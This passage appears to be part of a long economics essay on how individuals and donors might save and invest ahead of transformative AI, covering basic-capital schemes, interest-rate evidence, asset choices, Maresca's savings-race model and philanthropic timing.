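| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Taxes may shrink them; less necessary while payments last |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | May dilute them; less necessary if dividends are large |
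| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | May dilute them; replaces much of a small nest egg |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can also direct, shut down or destroy | As above, with stronger protection against losing the income |

Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, would make savings less necessary for essentials but leave people to pay for everything else.

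How these schemes are funded could matter more than which one is chosen. If a fund buys shares at the market price with money from a land tax, existing shareholders lose nothing. If the government instead makes every company give it new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, it ends up with 20% of each company, and every other shareholder's stake shrinks by 20%. A small saver who received an equal portion of that fund might still gain overall, because most of its value would come from people who own far more.

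The main argument for giving people capital rather than cash is that income from the state may not last once people have no work to withhold. A kill switch that let people stop the machines would restore some of their bargaining power, although Trammell and Ho acknowledge that it would be very dangerous if done badly. They also think the worry about state income may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work earns little, and taxpayers keep this going by supporting a legal system that punishes those who cheat.

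Experience with oil suggests that a government with a large new source of income could either share it widely or keep it for a few. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Private savings would be more useful under a government like Equatorial Guinea's, but such a government would also be less likely to honour them.

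Basic capital might make private savings safer even while diluting them. Trammell and Ho suggest that widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. If every voter held shares, a government that wanted to cancel them would face much more opposition than if shareholders were a small minority. Basic income offers less of this protection, because people who own no shares don't directly lose anything when the government takes someone else's.

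### Whether to plan for the worst cases

One reader told Kokotajlo that people should plan mainly for long-lasting futures they can affect. On this view, they can mostly ignore futures in which everyone dies soon, unless those are the most likely. In reply to a similar objection, Kokotajlo said that savers should still discount the value of their savings by the probability of such futures, even if they cannot prevent them.

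Both are right about different decisions. A person choosing which shares to hold can ignore the futures in which everybody dies, because all the shares are equally useless to her there. But a person choosing between a holiday now and savings later can't, because she will have had the holiday whatever happens next. If p is the probability that she dies before she can use the money, and V is what a saved dollar would be worth to her if she lived, saving is better when

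(1 − p)·V > 1

V has to be at least 1.11 if p is 10%, 2 if p is 50%, and 10 if p is 90%. The reader who wanted to set such futures aside later added that they do make saving less attractive, but only slightly unless their probability is high. That is fair at 10%. But at 50%, a saved dollar has to be worth twice as much as a dollar spent today, which would rule out many plans that otherwise look sensible.

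A different reply was that even unlikely catastrophes deserve attention if the planner can make them less likely. This matters little for personal spending, since one household's savings will hardly change the risk. For someone who saves to have influence, spending a dollar to reduce the risk now also makes it more likely that anyone will be around to use the savings.

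## How much savings might grow, and in which assets

R, the growth multiple in the rule for saving, depends on which assets the saver owns and how much of the expected growth from AI is already reflected in their prices. If everybody expects a company to grow tenfold, its shares are already expensive, and somebody who buys them today earns an ordinary return even if it does. To earn an extraordinary return, a saver usually has to be right about AI when other investors are wrong. Interest rates are useful for judging what investors expect, because rapid growth should affect rates whichever companies succeed.

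### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Economists often relate it to growth with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η·g

where

- r is the real interest rate;
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait;
- g is the yearly growth of what people consume;
- η is how strongly people dislike having much more in one year than in another.

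If ρ is 1% and η is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year. With η = 1, the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her spending, so a dollar next year is worth about 77 cents to her now. She will lend only if she gets about 30% interest, plus 1% for her impatience. When everyone expects to be that much richer, few people want to lend and many want to borrow, so the rate rises. With η = 2, growth of 30% would give a rate of 61%.

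Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because people who think they will be dead have no reason to save either. If people see a 5% chance each year that everyone dies, they want about 5 percentage points more interest, so the 3% rate becomes about 8%. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push rates up. Maresca (2025) argues in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that rivalry among savers does too.

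### What long-term rates can reveal

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It considered two extreme cases: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. Expecting either should raise rates, so low rates would suggest that investors expect neither.

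The argument needs evidence that growth raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues first looked at inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation in a few decades of overlapping data, so they also tested whether rates moved when forecasters changed their long-term growth forecasts, or when new patents gave investors reason to expect more growth. For ordinary bonds, they estimated real rates by subtracting professional inflation forecasts, using surveys from 89 countries. All these tests supported the link, whereas earlier studies had often found a weak or even negative one. None of the data includes an economy growing by 30% a year because of AI, so the theory has only been tested on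 much smaller changes.

In the post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still ordinary by historical standards. He thinks a rate at that level shows that investors are not at all confident of 30% growth in the next few decades, though it would be compatible with a boom like that of the late 1990s.

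The Ramsey rule can show roughly how confident they could be. Suppose the economy either grows by 2% a year for 30 years, or grows by 2% for 20 years and then by 30% for ten. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, the 30-year rate should be:

| Chance of the ten explosive years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond's price averages over both futures, and its payment is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich. The price mostly reflects the future in which nothing dramatic happens. A chance of extinction has a similar effect, and a 50% chance within 30 years would give a rate of 5.3%. A real rate of 2.75% is therefore hard to reconcile with near-certainty about either outcome. But a 10% chance would change the rate by only a third of a percentage point, which central banks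 and government borrowing could easily hide.

Critics also question whether the rule fits this kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones. New goods could keep people saving, because even a rich person who has enough of everything may want money for a treatment that nobody has invented yet. One reader of the original post doubted that people who expect to die would borrow and spend.

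Another objection is that the rule treats the whole population as one person. Another paper by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who rely on safe ones fear for their wages and try to save more. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6 percentage points to more than 20. These numbers come from a model and aren't a forecast, but if the model is right, a worried worker who kept everything in the bank would miss almost all of the growth.

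### How bonds react to AI news

If investors take transformative AI seriously, the price of a 20-year government bond should move when they learn something new about AI. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such movements around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks American government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it.

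Bond yields fell. A bond's yield is the yearly return it offers at its current price, so it falls when the price rises. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. If releases had no effect, results as extreme as theirs would occur about 4% of the time when they counted 15 days on each side of a release, and about 13% of the time when they counted 30. They then split the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. The two figures fell to 0.7% and 4% for the 17 releases where forecasters had done so, which is much stronger evidence of an effect. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

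The result doesn't depend on any single release, but leaving out certain groups of two or three makes it statistically weak. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi had already found that yields fell around releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the good-news releases of 2025. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reacted clearly.

Under the Ramsey rule, however, good news about AI should make yields rise. Read literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. They call these estimates surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, who save most of the gains, partly in bonds.

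Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest a third. Faster growth would improve the American government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern there. Whether yields rise or fall may also depend on the kind of AI model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

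Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used three-day windows, which leave less room for unrelated news. They estimated the real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the AI windows. The direction matches Andrews and Farboodi's result, though the two tests aren't independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch took their dates from the earlier research. The total fall is also much smaller than the sum implied by Andrews and Farboodi's average of 0.1 points for each of 30 releases. Much of the movement that Andrews and Farboodi measured came in the two or three weeks before a release, when it is harder to be sure that AI was the cause.

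Bond investors probably react to AI, but these studies can't show what those investors expect AI to do. A saver therefore can't treat low rates as proof that AI will disappoint, or falling yields as proof that a boom is coming.

### Could savings grow 10 to 100 times?

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson think the market greatly underestimates transformative AI. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast about research still at an early stage, they argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply their money, plausibly by 10 to 100 times. They conclude that large donors should wait before giving most of their money, but consider the case much weaker for small donors. A small investor earns the same percentage return on a share as a billionaire does, but may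 not have the same access to private companies.

Multiplying your money by 10 in ten years requires a return of 26% a year, and multiplying it by 100 requires 58%. Over five years, the same gains require 58% and 151% a year.

One objection to expecting high returns is that other investors are looking for them too. A commenter on the newsletter of Manifund, a charity-funding platform, wrote that anyone who could easily find such returns should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Another replied that people who expected AGI had already found some obvious investments, including Anthropic, Nvidia and specialist AI funds, and that these had recently done far better than the S&P 500. The first commenter said he owned as much of these as he could, but argued that if Nvidia's future gains were obvious, more people would buy its shares and push up the price until those gains were gone.

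The past gains suggest that investors once underestimated AI, but not that they still do, since anyone who buys now pays the higher price. Competition might be slow to correct this mistake, though, because a trader who expects everyone to die can't collect the winnings, and one who expects everything to become nearly free has little use for them. Either could still profit if other investors changed their minds first, but that might take years, and a trader who had borrowed to make the bet could go bankrupt while waiting.

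An asset that would multiply in value many times in one future can also be a poor bet overall. Suppose a share will be worth 100 times its current price if transformative AI arrives soon, and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, the current price is fair if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% will expect to get back ten times their money on average, but by their own estimate they still have a 90% chance of losing everything.

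A company's size also makes hundredfold growth harder. A company worth $1.4 trillion would grow to $140 trillion, or 28% of today's world wealth if that is about $500 trillion. Even if nothing else lost value, the company would make up 22% of the new total. A company already worth $5 trillion would end up worth as much as all of today's world wealth. Tenfold growth is much easier to imagine, since it would bring the $1.4 trillion company to $14 trillion.

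Other wealth would probably grow too, however. If total wealth grew tenfold, the $140 trillion company would be only 2.8% of it. At 30% a year, wealth takes nearly nine years to grow tenfold and about seventeen and a half to grow a hundredfold. A fund that holds every company can't grow a hundredfold unless their combined value does.

An already huge company can grow a hundredfold only if the whole world becomes vastly richer or the company comes to own a very large share of the world's wealth. A much richer world would lower m for personal spending, and governments would have strong reasons to tax or take over a company that owned so much, which could lower h. A smaller company could grow a hundredfold without either problem, but a saver would have to pick the right one from among many.

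### How the main assets compare

The table shows how six kinds of asset might respond to the transition. It is not investment advice, which would have to account for a person's job, debts and taxes.

| Asset | What would make it do well | What would make it fail | How a saver can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Short-term interest rates rise with growth | Inflation, or rates stuck near zero | Bank account or money-market fund |
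| Long-term government bonds | Interest rates fall | Interest rates jump, or inflation erodes fixed payments | Directly or through a fund |
| Broad share fund | Profits rise across many companies | Private companies take most of the gains, or high rates push prices down | Low-cost index fund |
| AI developers | A few companies keep a lead and charge high prices | Rivals copy their models, or the state takes control | Shares in large technology companies; some developers are private |
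| Chip and power companies | Computing and electricity stay scarce | Companies build too much, or a new technology replaces theirs | Individual shares or specialist funds |
| Land | Space stays scarce while other goods become plentiful | People no longer need to live near jobs, or land taxes rise | A home, farmland or a property fund |

A rise in interest rates can sharply reduce the value of long-term bonds but not of cash, though both look safe. Suppose a saver buys a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes one payment at the end and yields 2.75%. If the market rate then jumps to 5.75%, the bond loses 58% of its value. If she holds it to the end, she still receives $2.26 after inflation for each dollar invested, but she may badly need the money before then. Cash keeps its value in this case and soon earns the higher rate. A homeowner with a long fixed-rate mortgage is even better placed,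 because she keeps paying the old rate, as long as she still has an income to pay it with.

Shares are harder to judge. Chow and colleagues point out that rapid growth raises future profits, but also raises the interest rate that investors use to value those profits today. A simple formula divides a company's yearly dividend by the interest rate minus the growth rate of dividends. If the Ramsey rule sets the interest rate, and dividends grow as fast as the economy, then

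price of $1 of yearly dividends = 1 / (ρ + (η − 1)·g)

With ρ = 1% and η = 1, the price is $100 whether growth is 2% or 30%. With η = 2, it is $33 at 2% growth and only $3.23 at 30%, so share prices would fall by 90% when investors learned that explosive growth was about to start. Shareholders would then earn 61% a year and recover their losses after about five years. The formula shows that investors can correctly predict explosive growth and still lose most of their money at first, though it ignores risk and assumes that growth never slows.

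A saver choosing between AI developers and their suppliers needs to judge what will stay scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy that no longer needs human thinking. In that economy, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, its share of income approaches 100%, and the share going to AI services falls towards zero. That would favour the owners of chip factories and power stations over the owners of software. But a shortage can attract so much new construction that the profits disappear, as Korinek and Suh expect with computing power. So a saver who buys chip shares also needs to be right about how long the shortage will last.

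Land is harder to make more of, so its rents could grow quickly if rich people competed for space or robot factories needed it. But higher interest rates also push down the value of land. If the rent never changes, a rise from 3% to 6% halves the land's value. Homes share this weakness, on top of those that Trammell and Patel describe.

A saver who buys a broad share fund doesn't have to choose between developers and chip makers. The fund will hold many losers along with any winner that sells shares to the public. Its R in the rule for saving will probably be lower than that of the best AI company, but much easier to get.

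### Owning shares in what might replace you

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) argues that people buy AI shares partly as insurance. If AI suddenly takes over their work, they lose their wages, but the shares should do well. Demand for this insurance would raise the price of AI shares and so lower their average return.

Even so, the shares could be a good purchase for someone whose work AI might soon do. They pay out when she has lost her salary and a dollar is worth most to her, so R and m are high in the same futures. The shares are riskier for an engineer at an AI company, who could lose his job, his savings and the value of his company shares in the same month if the industry crashes.

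Publicly traded AI shares provide incomplete insurance because some of the most valuable AI companies may be private. In Chen's model, investors can buy publicly traded AI shares but can't trade restricted ones, and he thinks most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear if they could. If a private developer grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion before it sells shares to the public, an index fund that buys it then will have missed a tenfold gain. Some listed companies own part of a private developer, but they also own many other assets, so the developer's growth has less effect on their share prices.

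Shareholders can also earn less than a company's growth would suggest. AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and they often issue new shares to pay for it. If a company's value grows tenfold while its number of shares doubles, each share is worth only five times as much.

### Crashes, concentrated bets and taxes

People who invest in AI could be ruined even if the transition arrives on schedule. Halperin draws a comparison with the late 1990s, when investors were right that the internet would be important and many of them still lost a fortune. If an AI share falls by 80% and then rises tenfold, someone who held it throughout doubles their money, but someone who lost their job and had to sell at the bottom keeps only a fifth. If the investor borrowed half the purchase price, a 50% fall wipes out everything they put in.

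Cash is useful despite its low return. A saver with enough in the bank for a year or two without work is less likely to have to sell shares during a crash. Cash also suits money she expects to need soon, since shares would have less time to recover from a fall.

A saver can make a concentrated bet with only part of her savings. Suppose she puts 10% into AI companies and the other 90% keeps its value. If the AI companies grow a hundredfold, she ends up with 10.9 times what she started with. If they grow tenfold, she has 1.9 times as much, and if they fail completely, she loses a tenth. Had she put in everything, she would have 100 times her savings in the best of these cases and nothing in the worst. For personal spending, the difference between 10.9 and 100 times her savings may matter much less than the difference between keeping 90% and having nothing. Someone saving for influence may value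 the larger amount much more, but if they bet everything and the companies fail, they lose all of their future influence.

Taxes also reduce R, and by more if the saver trades often. Suppose an investment grows tenfold in ten years and the tax on gains is 20%. A saver who sells only at the end keeps 8.2 times the original sum. One who sells and buys again every year keeps about 6.6 times, because each year's tax leaves less to reinvest. In many countries, savers also pay tax on gains that only match inflation.

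Retirement accounts can avoid or delay much of this tax, but they often penalise early withdrawals. A forty-year-old who thinks her job may disappear in five years may need her savings before she can withdraw them without a penalty. Some of them may therefore be worth more to her in an ordinary account, even though she would pay more tax on them.

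## What happens when everyone else saves too

A saver whose investments grow tenfold may gain no influence at all, because everyone else's investments may have grown tenfold too. Her share of all wealth changes like this:

share afterwards = share before × (growth of her wealth ÷ growth of all wealth)

Growth here means any change in someone's wealth, including from saving and spending as well as investment returns. Suppose a saver owns $200,000 and the world's wealth is $500 trillion, so her share is one part in 2.5 billion.

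| Her wealth | All wealth | Her share | What she can buy if prices hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | ×10 | Unchanged | ×10 |
| ×10 | ×4 | ×2.5 | ×10 |
| ×3 | ×10 | ×0.3 | ×3 |

In the last row, she loses most of her share and can still buy three times as much food, medicine and computing as before.

When she has to compete for something, her money matters relative to her rivals' money, not the world's total. Someone who wants to swing a local election competes only with what other people spend on that election. In the rule for saving, rivals' gains lower m when the money is for a contest like that, but not when it is for groceries.

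### A race for AI labour

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of what people would do if they expected such a competition. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, many identical households earn wages and own capital. Each year they decide how much to consume, invest in capital, and lend to one another through bonds. They know transformative AI might arrive in any year, but they don't know which one.

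When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, so the wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household gets a permanent allotment of AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

household's AI labour ÷ average AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ average of (k/K)^λ over all households

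Here k is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly wealth affects a household's share of AI labour. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. If one household is twice as rich as another, it gets 67% of their combined AI labour when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 2, and 94% when λ is 4.

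An extra dollar of capital therefore earns its ordinary return plus a chance of more AI labour. That chance is worth roughly

p·λ·W/k

where p is the probability that AI arrives next year and W is the value today of all the wages that the household's AI labour would earn. W is enormous. Maresca's households discount the future by only 1% a year, and with his assumptions the growth in wages is cancelled out by the falling value of money to people who are getting richer. A permanent stream of wages is then worth about 99 years of today's wages. For a household with a wage of $50,000 and capital of $500,000, W is about $5 million. With λ = 1 and a 1% chance of arrival next year, an extra dollar of capital brings another 10 cents, on top of its normal return. Anyone offered that would want to save more.

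For the arrival date, Maresca used two sets of probabilities. One roughly follows the published forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the other follows Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. He then worked backwards from the distant future to find what households would do in each year. The interest rates in the first year were:

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
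|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The rows with λ = 0 include only the effect of expected growth, which raises long-term rates under the Ramsey rule but barely changes one-year rates. The rest of the increase comes from competition for AI labour. Most of the increase comes from letting wealth count in that competition at all, and making it count more than proportionally adds little. With the Metaculus dates, one-year rates climb steeply for about five years, then decline if transformative AI still hasn't arrived. Maresca says rates settle at about 35% after it arrives, though his formula gives about 31%.

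Households also start out saving around 80% of everything the economy produces. Without the competition, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca concedes that 80% is extreme and that real households would respond less.

All this saving builds up a lot of capital, which lowers the return capital earns in production, but interest rates stay high. In the model, only capital counts towards a household's allotment of AI labour, so anyone who lends money instead of holding capital gives up some of that allotment and wants compensation. If capital earns 2% from production and bonds pay 10%, people who hold capital are accepting a return 8 points lower to get more AI labour when AI arrives. A high interest rate in this model therefore doesn't show that businesses have found good uses for the money.

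### Why dropping out is costly

Maresca compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. In an invented example, two households each own capital of 100 and have another 20 to spend or save. Spending the 20 now is worth 20 to a household. Saving it is worth only 15, before counting any income from AI, because the household prefers to spend now. AI labour will later bring in income worth 300, which the two households split in proportion to their capital (λ = 1).

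| | Other household spends | Other household saves |
|---|---|---|
| She spends | 170 | 156 |
| She saves | 179 | 165 |

The numbers are what she ends up with, not counting her original capital. Whatever the other household does, she gains about 9 by saving. The other household reasons the same way, so both save, and each gets 165 instead of the 170 they would have had if neither had saved. They split the AI income equally in both cases, so the only effect of saving is that they miss two holidays.

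For an individual, the important comparison is in the right-hand column. The race is futile for the two households together, but it isn't sensible for her to drop out while the other carries on, because she would fall from 165 to 156.

The pressure to save is greater in a large population. With only two households, her own saving noticeably raises the total that her wealth is measured against. Among millions it doesn't, so if everyone else saves and she spends, her allotment falls by a sixth and she ends up with 145. Millions of people also can't easily agree to stop saving.

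A government could end the race by sharing out the income from AI equally, whatever people own. She would then get 150 from AI in every case, and spending would be better than saving by 5. If she isn't sure which system will apply, saving is still worth it in the large population as long as the chance of a split by wealth is above 20%. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum post by Maresca and a co-author, similarly suggests that a basic income tied to the use of AI would help people before AI arrives as well as afterwards, because they would have less reason to compete.

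### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is the formula for sharing out AI labour, which Maresca chose rather than derived. He says the rich might get more through markets or politics, but leaves the details open. In his model, everything depends on one date, after which nobody's allotment changes. A real transition would probably last several years, during which people could buy more shares, lose them or vote for a different system, so being a little poorer on a particular day would matter much less.

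Companies can build more data centres, so the total amount of AI labour is not fixed, and one household's gain need not be another's loss. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats artificial labour as something that people can accumulate, like other capital. Under that assumption, someone who didn't buy AI labour at the start could buy newly built AI labour later, provided she had the income.

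A commenter on the forum post doubted that the dilemma was real. Savings pay for data centres, so more saving could bring transformative AI sooner, and everyone would enjoy the benefits earlier. In the two-household example, if joint saving raised the income from AI from 300 to 320, each household would end up with 175, which is more than the 170 they get by spending. Maresca called this a reasonable criticism and thought that both effects were probably at work. He added that the extra capital would eventually raise consumption even if transformative AI never came. The objection matters far more for judging the race as a whole than for any one saver's choice, because one person's money won't noticeably hasten AI. People who think that AI is already advancing too fast will see a faster arrival as a drawback.

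The assumption that households are identical is a bigger problem for someone with modest savings. A higher λ makes everybody more eager to save if they all start out equal, but it can make saving useless for the poor if they don't. If one household is ten times richer than another, the poorer one gets a tenth as much AI labour when λ is 1, but only one ten-thousandth as much when λ is 4. Doubling its wealth would raise that to a fifth in the first case, but only to 1/625 in the second. Maresca thinks λ may well be above 1, since control of AI could be concentrated among the richest. If he is right, the competition to save is mostly among them, and a small saver loses very little by staying out of it.

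Maresca also assumes that every household has the same beliefs, so nobody can get ahead. But people who expect transformative AI before their neighbours do could save while the neighbours carry on spending. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* therefore advises readers to consider cutting their spending and building up investments before short timelines become widely accepted, unless they are very pessimistic about AI or expect almost instant abundance. The advice is sensible if wealth will decide who controls AI labour, but the head start can disappear. A saver with 120 when everyone else has 100 is 20% ahead. If the others later save enough to reach 120, she has to save more to stay ahead.

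### The donor's version

Large donors face a version of the same problem. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* describes a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion might become $10 billion. But other future donors also own AI shares, so the $100 billion a year they are expected to give would have grown tenfold too. The donor would then supply 1% of a $1 trillion pool.

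The donor's influence falls from 50% to 1% because a lot of new money arrives, mostly from people who already own shares but can't easily sell them yet. The tenfold returns cancel out, so they don't contribute to the fall. Even if nobody's shares rose, $1 billion in a pool of about $100 billion would be 1%.

Estimates of how much money is coming vary widely. Manifund's $100 billion matches the top of the range in Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), which is $37–100 billion a year. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls that range speculative. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated that charitable assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic were worth perhaps $400 billion. He thought donors might plausibly spend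 10% of this a year, or $40 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich donors had given away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. Many put the money into donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. At that rate, $400 billion would produce about $5 billion a year.

The table applies these figures to Manifund's donor, assuming that other donors keep giving their present $1 billion and that everybody's money grows tenfold.

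| New giving per year, at today's share prices | Donor's share now | Donor's share after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 1% |
| $40 billion | 50% | 2.4% |
| $5 billion | 50% | 14% |

The donor's share falls even with Reich's low rates, but by much less than Manifund's example suggests. The example also compares funding for a narrow field today with funding for a broad range of causes later. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so $1 billion can be half of the funding only in a small field such as AI safety, which received about $100–500 million in 2025, according to akrolsmir's *About me and Manifund*. The $100 billion would be spread over every cause the new donors care about. If AI safety received a tenth of Berger's $40 billion, the waiting donor would still supply about 17% of the field's funding.

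Manifund also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding. This assumption fits a political contest, where one side's money offsets the other's, better than it fits malaria nets. A net protects the same child however many nets other people buy, at least until every child has one.

Someone who gives $1,000 would see their share fall by the same proportion as the billionaire's, and may not own investments that grow tenfold. *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals to give before the new money arrives, and predicts that the money will come slowly and unevenly. If it does, small donors' gifts would still make up a noticeable part of a neglected project's budget for some time.

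Donors also have less reason to copy each other than Maresca's households do. In his model, a household has no reason to stop saving when others save. But if most donors wait, they will give little money today and a great deal later, which makes it better to give now. Waiting would be better if most donors gave now.

### Who is saving for this reason

People in the AI industry talk about such a race. Jasmine Sun, writing from San Francisco in April 2026, reported in *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night* that most people she knew in the industry "think the median person is screwed". The danger is popularly called the "permanent underclass", meaning people who own too little when their work loses its value and can never catch up. *The Permanent Grind Class* reports what people in Silicon Valley said when asked how much money it would take to escape. The usual minimum was about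 $10 million, though one friend of the writer wanted $50 million to provide for his parents and siblings too.

These are odd targets for people who fear falling behind. A fixed sum can guarantee a comfortable life if prices stay reasonable, but not a position relative to everyone else. If total wealth grew a hundredfold while the $10 million stayed in the bank, its owner's share would fall by 99%. Many of the people in these stories are also trying to earn more by working longer hours or starting companies, which is different from saving more of what they already earn.

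Expecting transformative AI can also lead people to save less. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes putting less aside for old age if AI is likely to transform the world first. One commenter there planned to do the reverse and buy shares in AI companies, as protection against losing their job. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Michael Dickens plans to spend all the money in his donor-advised fund before the singularity, since he thinks it won't matter afterwards.

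AI company staff own a great deal of stock in their employers, but they received it as pay, so we can infer little about their motives from it. Their choices once they can sell will be a better test. People racing to own the future should keep most of their shares, while people who just want to be safe should sell many and diversify. SpaceX's stock market listing in summer 2026 created an estimated 4,400 millionaires, and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) expects Anthropic and OpenAI to list soon. But some people will sell for other reasons. For instance, Ransohoff reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

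Interest rates are a rough check on whether most households are already saving for transformative AI. Maresca's model gives a 30-year rate of more than 12% when households compete for AI labour, and more than 5% when they expect rapid growth but don't compete. The real rate in March 2026 was 2.75%. Rates could be low for reasons he leaves out, but they make it very unlikely that most households already hold the beliefs in his model and are saving accordingly. The forum post accepts this, and uses the model to show what might happen if those beliefs spread.

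### Can a patient saver still gain share?

A saver's share of total wealth depends mainly on what rich people do with their money. If most people haven't started saving for transformative AI, someone who saves a lot should be able to overtake them, but overtaking people who have no wealth doesn't increase the saver's share. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no stocks.

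Saving more than other people, without earning higher returns, increases a person's share of total wealth slowly. If investments earn 20% a year but total wealth grows by only 15%, because owners spend the rest, someone who spends nothing increases their share by about half in ten years. They would lose that advantage if the rich earned higher returns, as the largest American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. After ten years, a dollar grows to $9.30 at 25% a year, compared with $6.20 at 20%.

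People without wages also have to live on their savings, and living expenses take up a much larger share of small savings than of large ones. In the next table, total wealth again grows by 15% a year, or about fourfold in ten years, and each saver earns 20%.

| | Wealth at the start | Wealth after ten years | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $30,000 a year from savings | $200,000 | $460,000 | −43% |
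| Spends $30,000 a year from savings | $20 million | $123 million | +52% |
| Basic income covers all spending | $200,000 | $1.24 million | +53% |

The saver in the first row is as patient as the multimillionaire in the second. Both spend the same amount, but the saver loses nearly half of her share even though her wealth more than doubles. A basic income would help her keep up, because she would not have to draw on her investments.

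Her best chance of increasing her share of total wealth is while she still earns a salary. If she owns $50,000 and saves $15,000 of her wages in a year, her wealth grows by 30% before any return. Someone with $5 million would have to save $1.5 million to match that. Trammell and Patel point out that young people catch up with older ones this way today, and that full automation would end it. After that, they think, an heir who spent the family fortune could hardly ever rebuild it.

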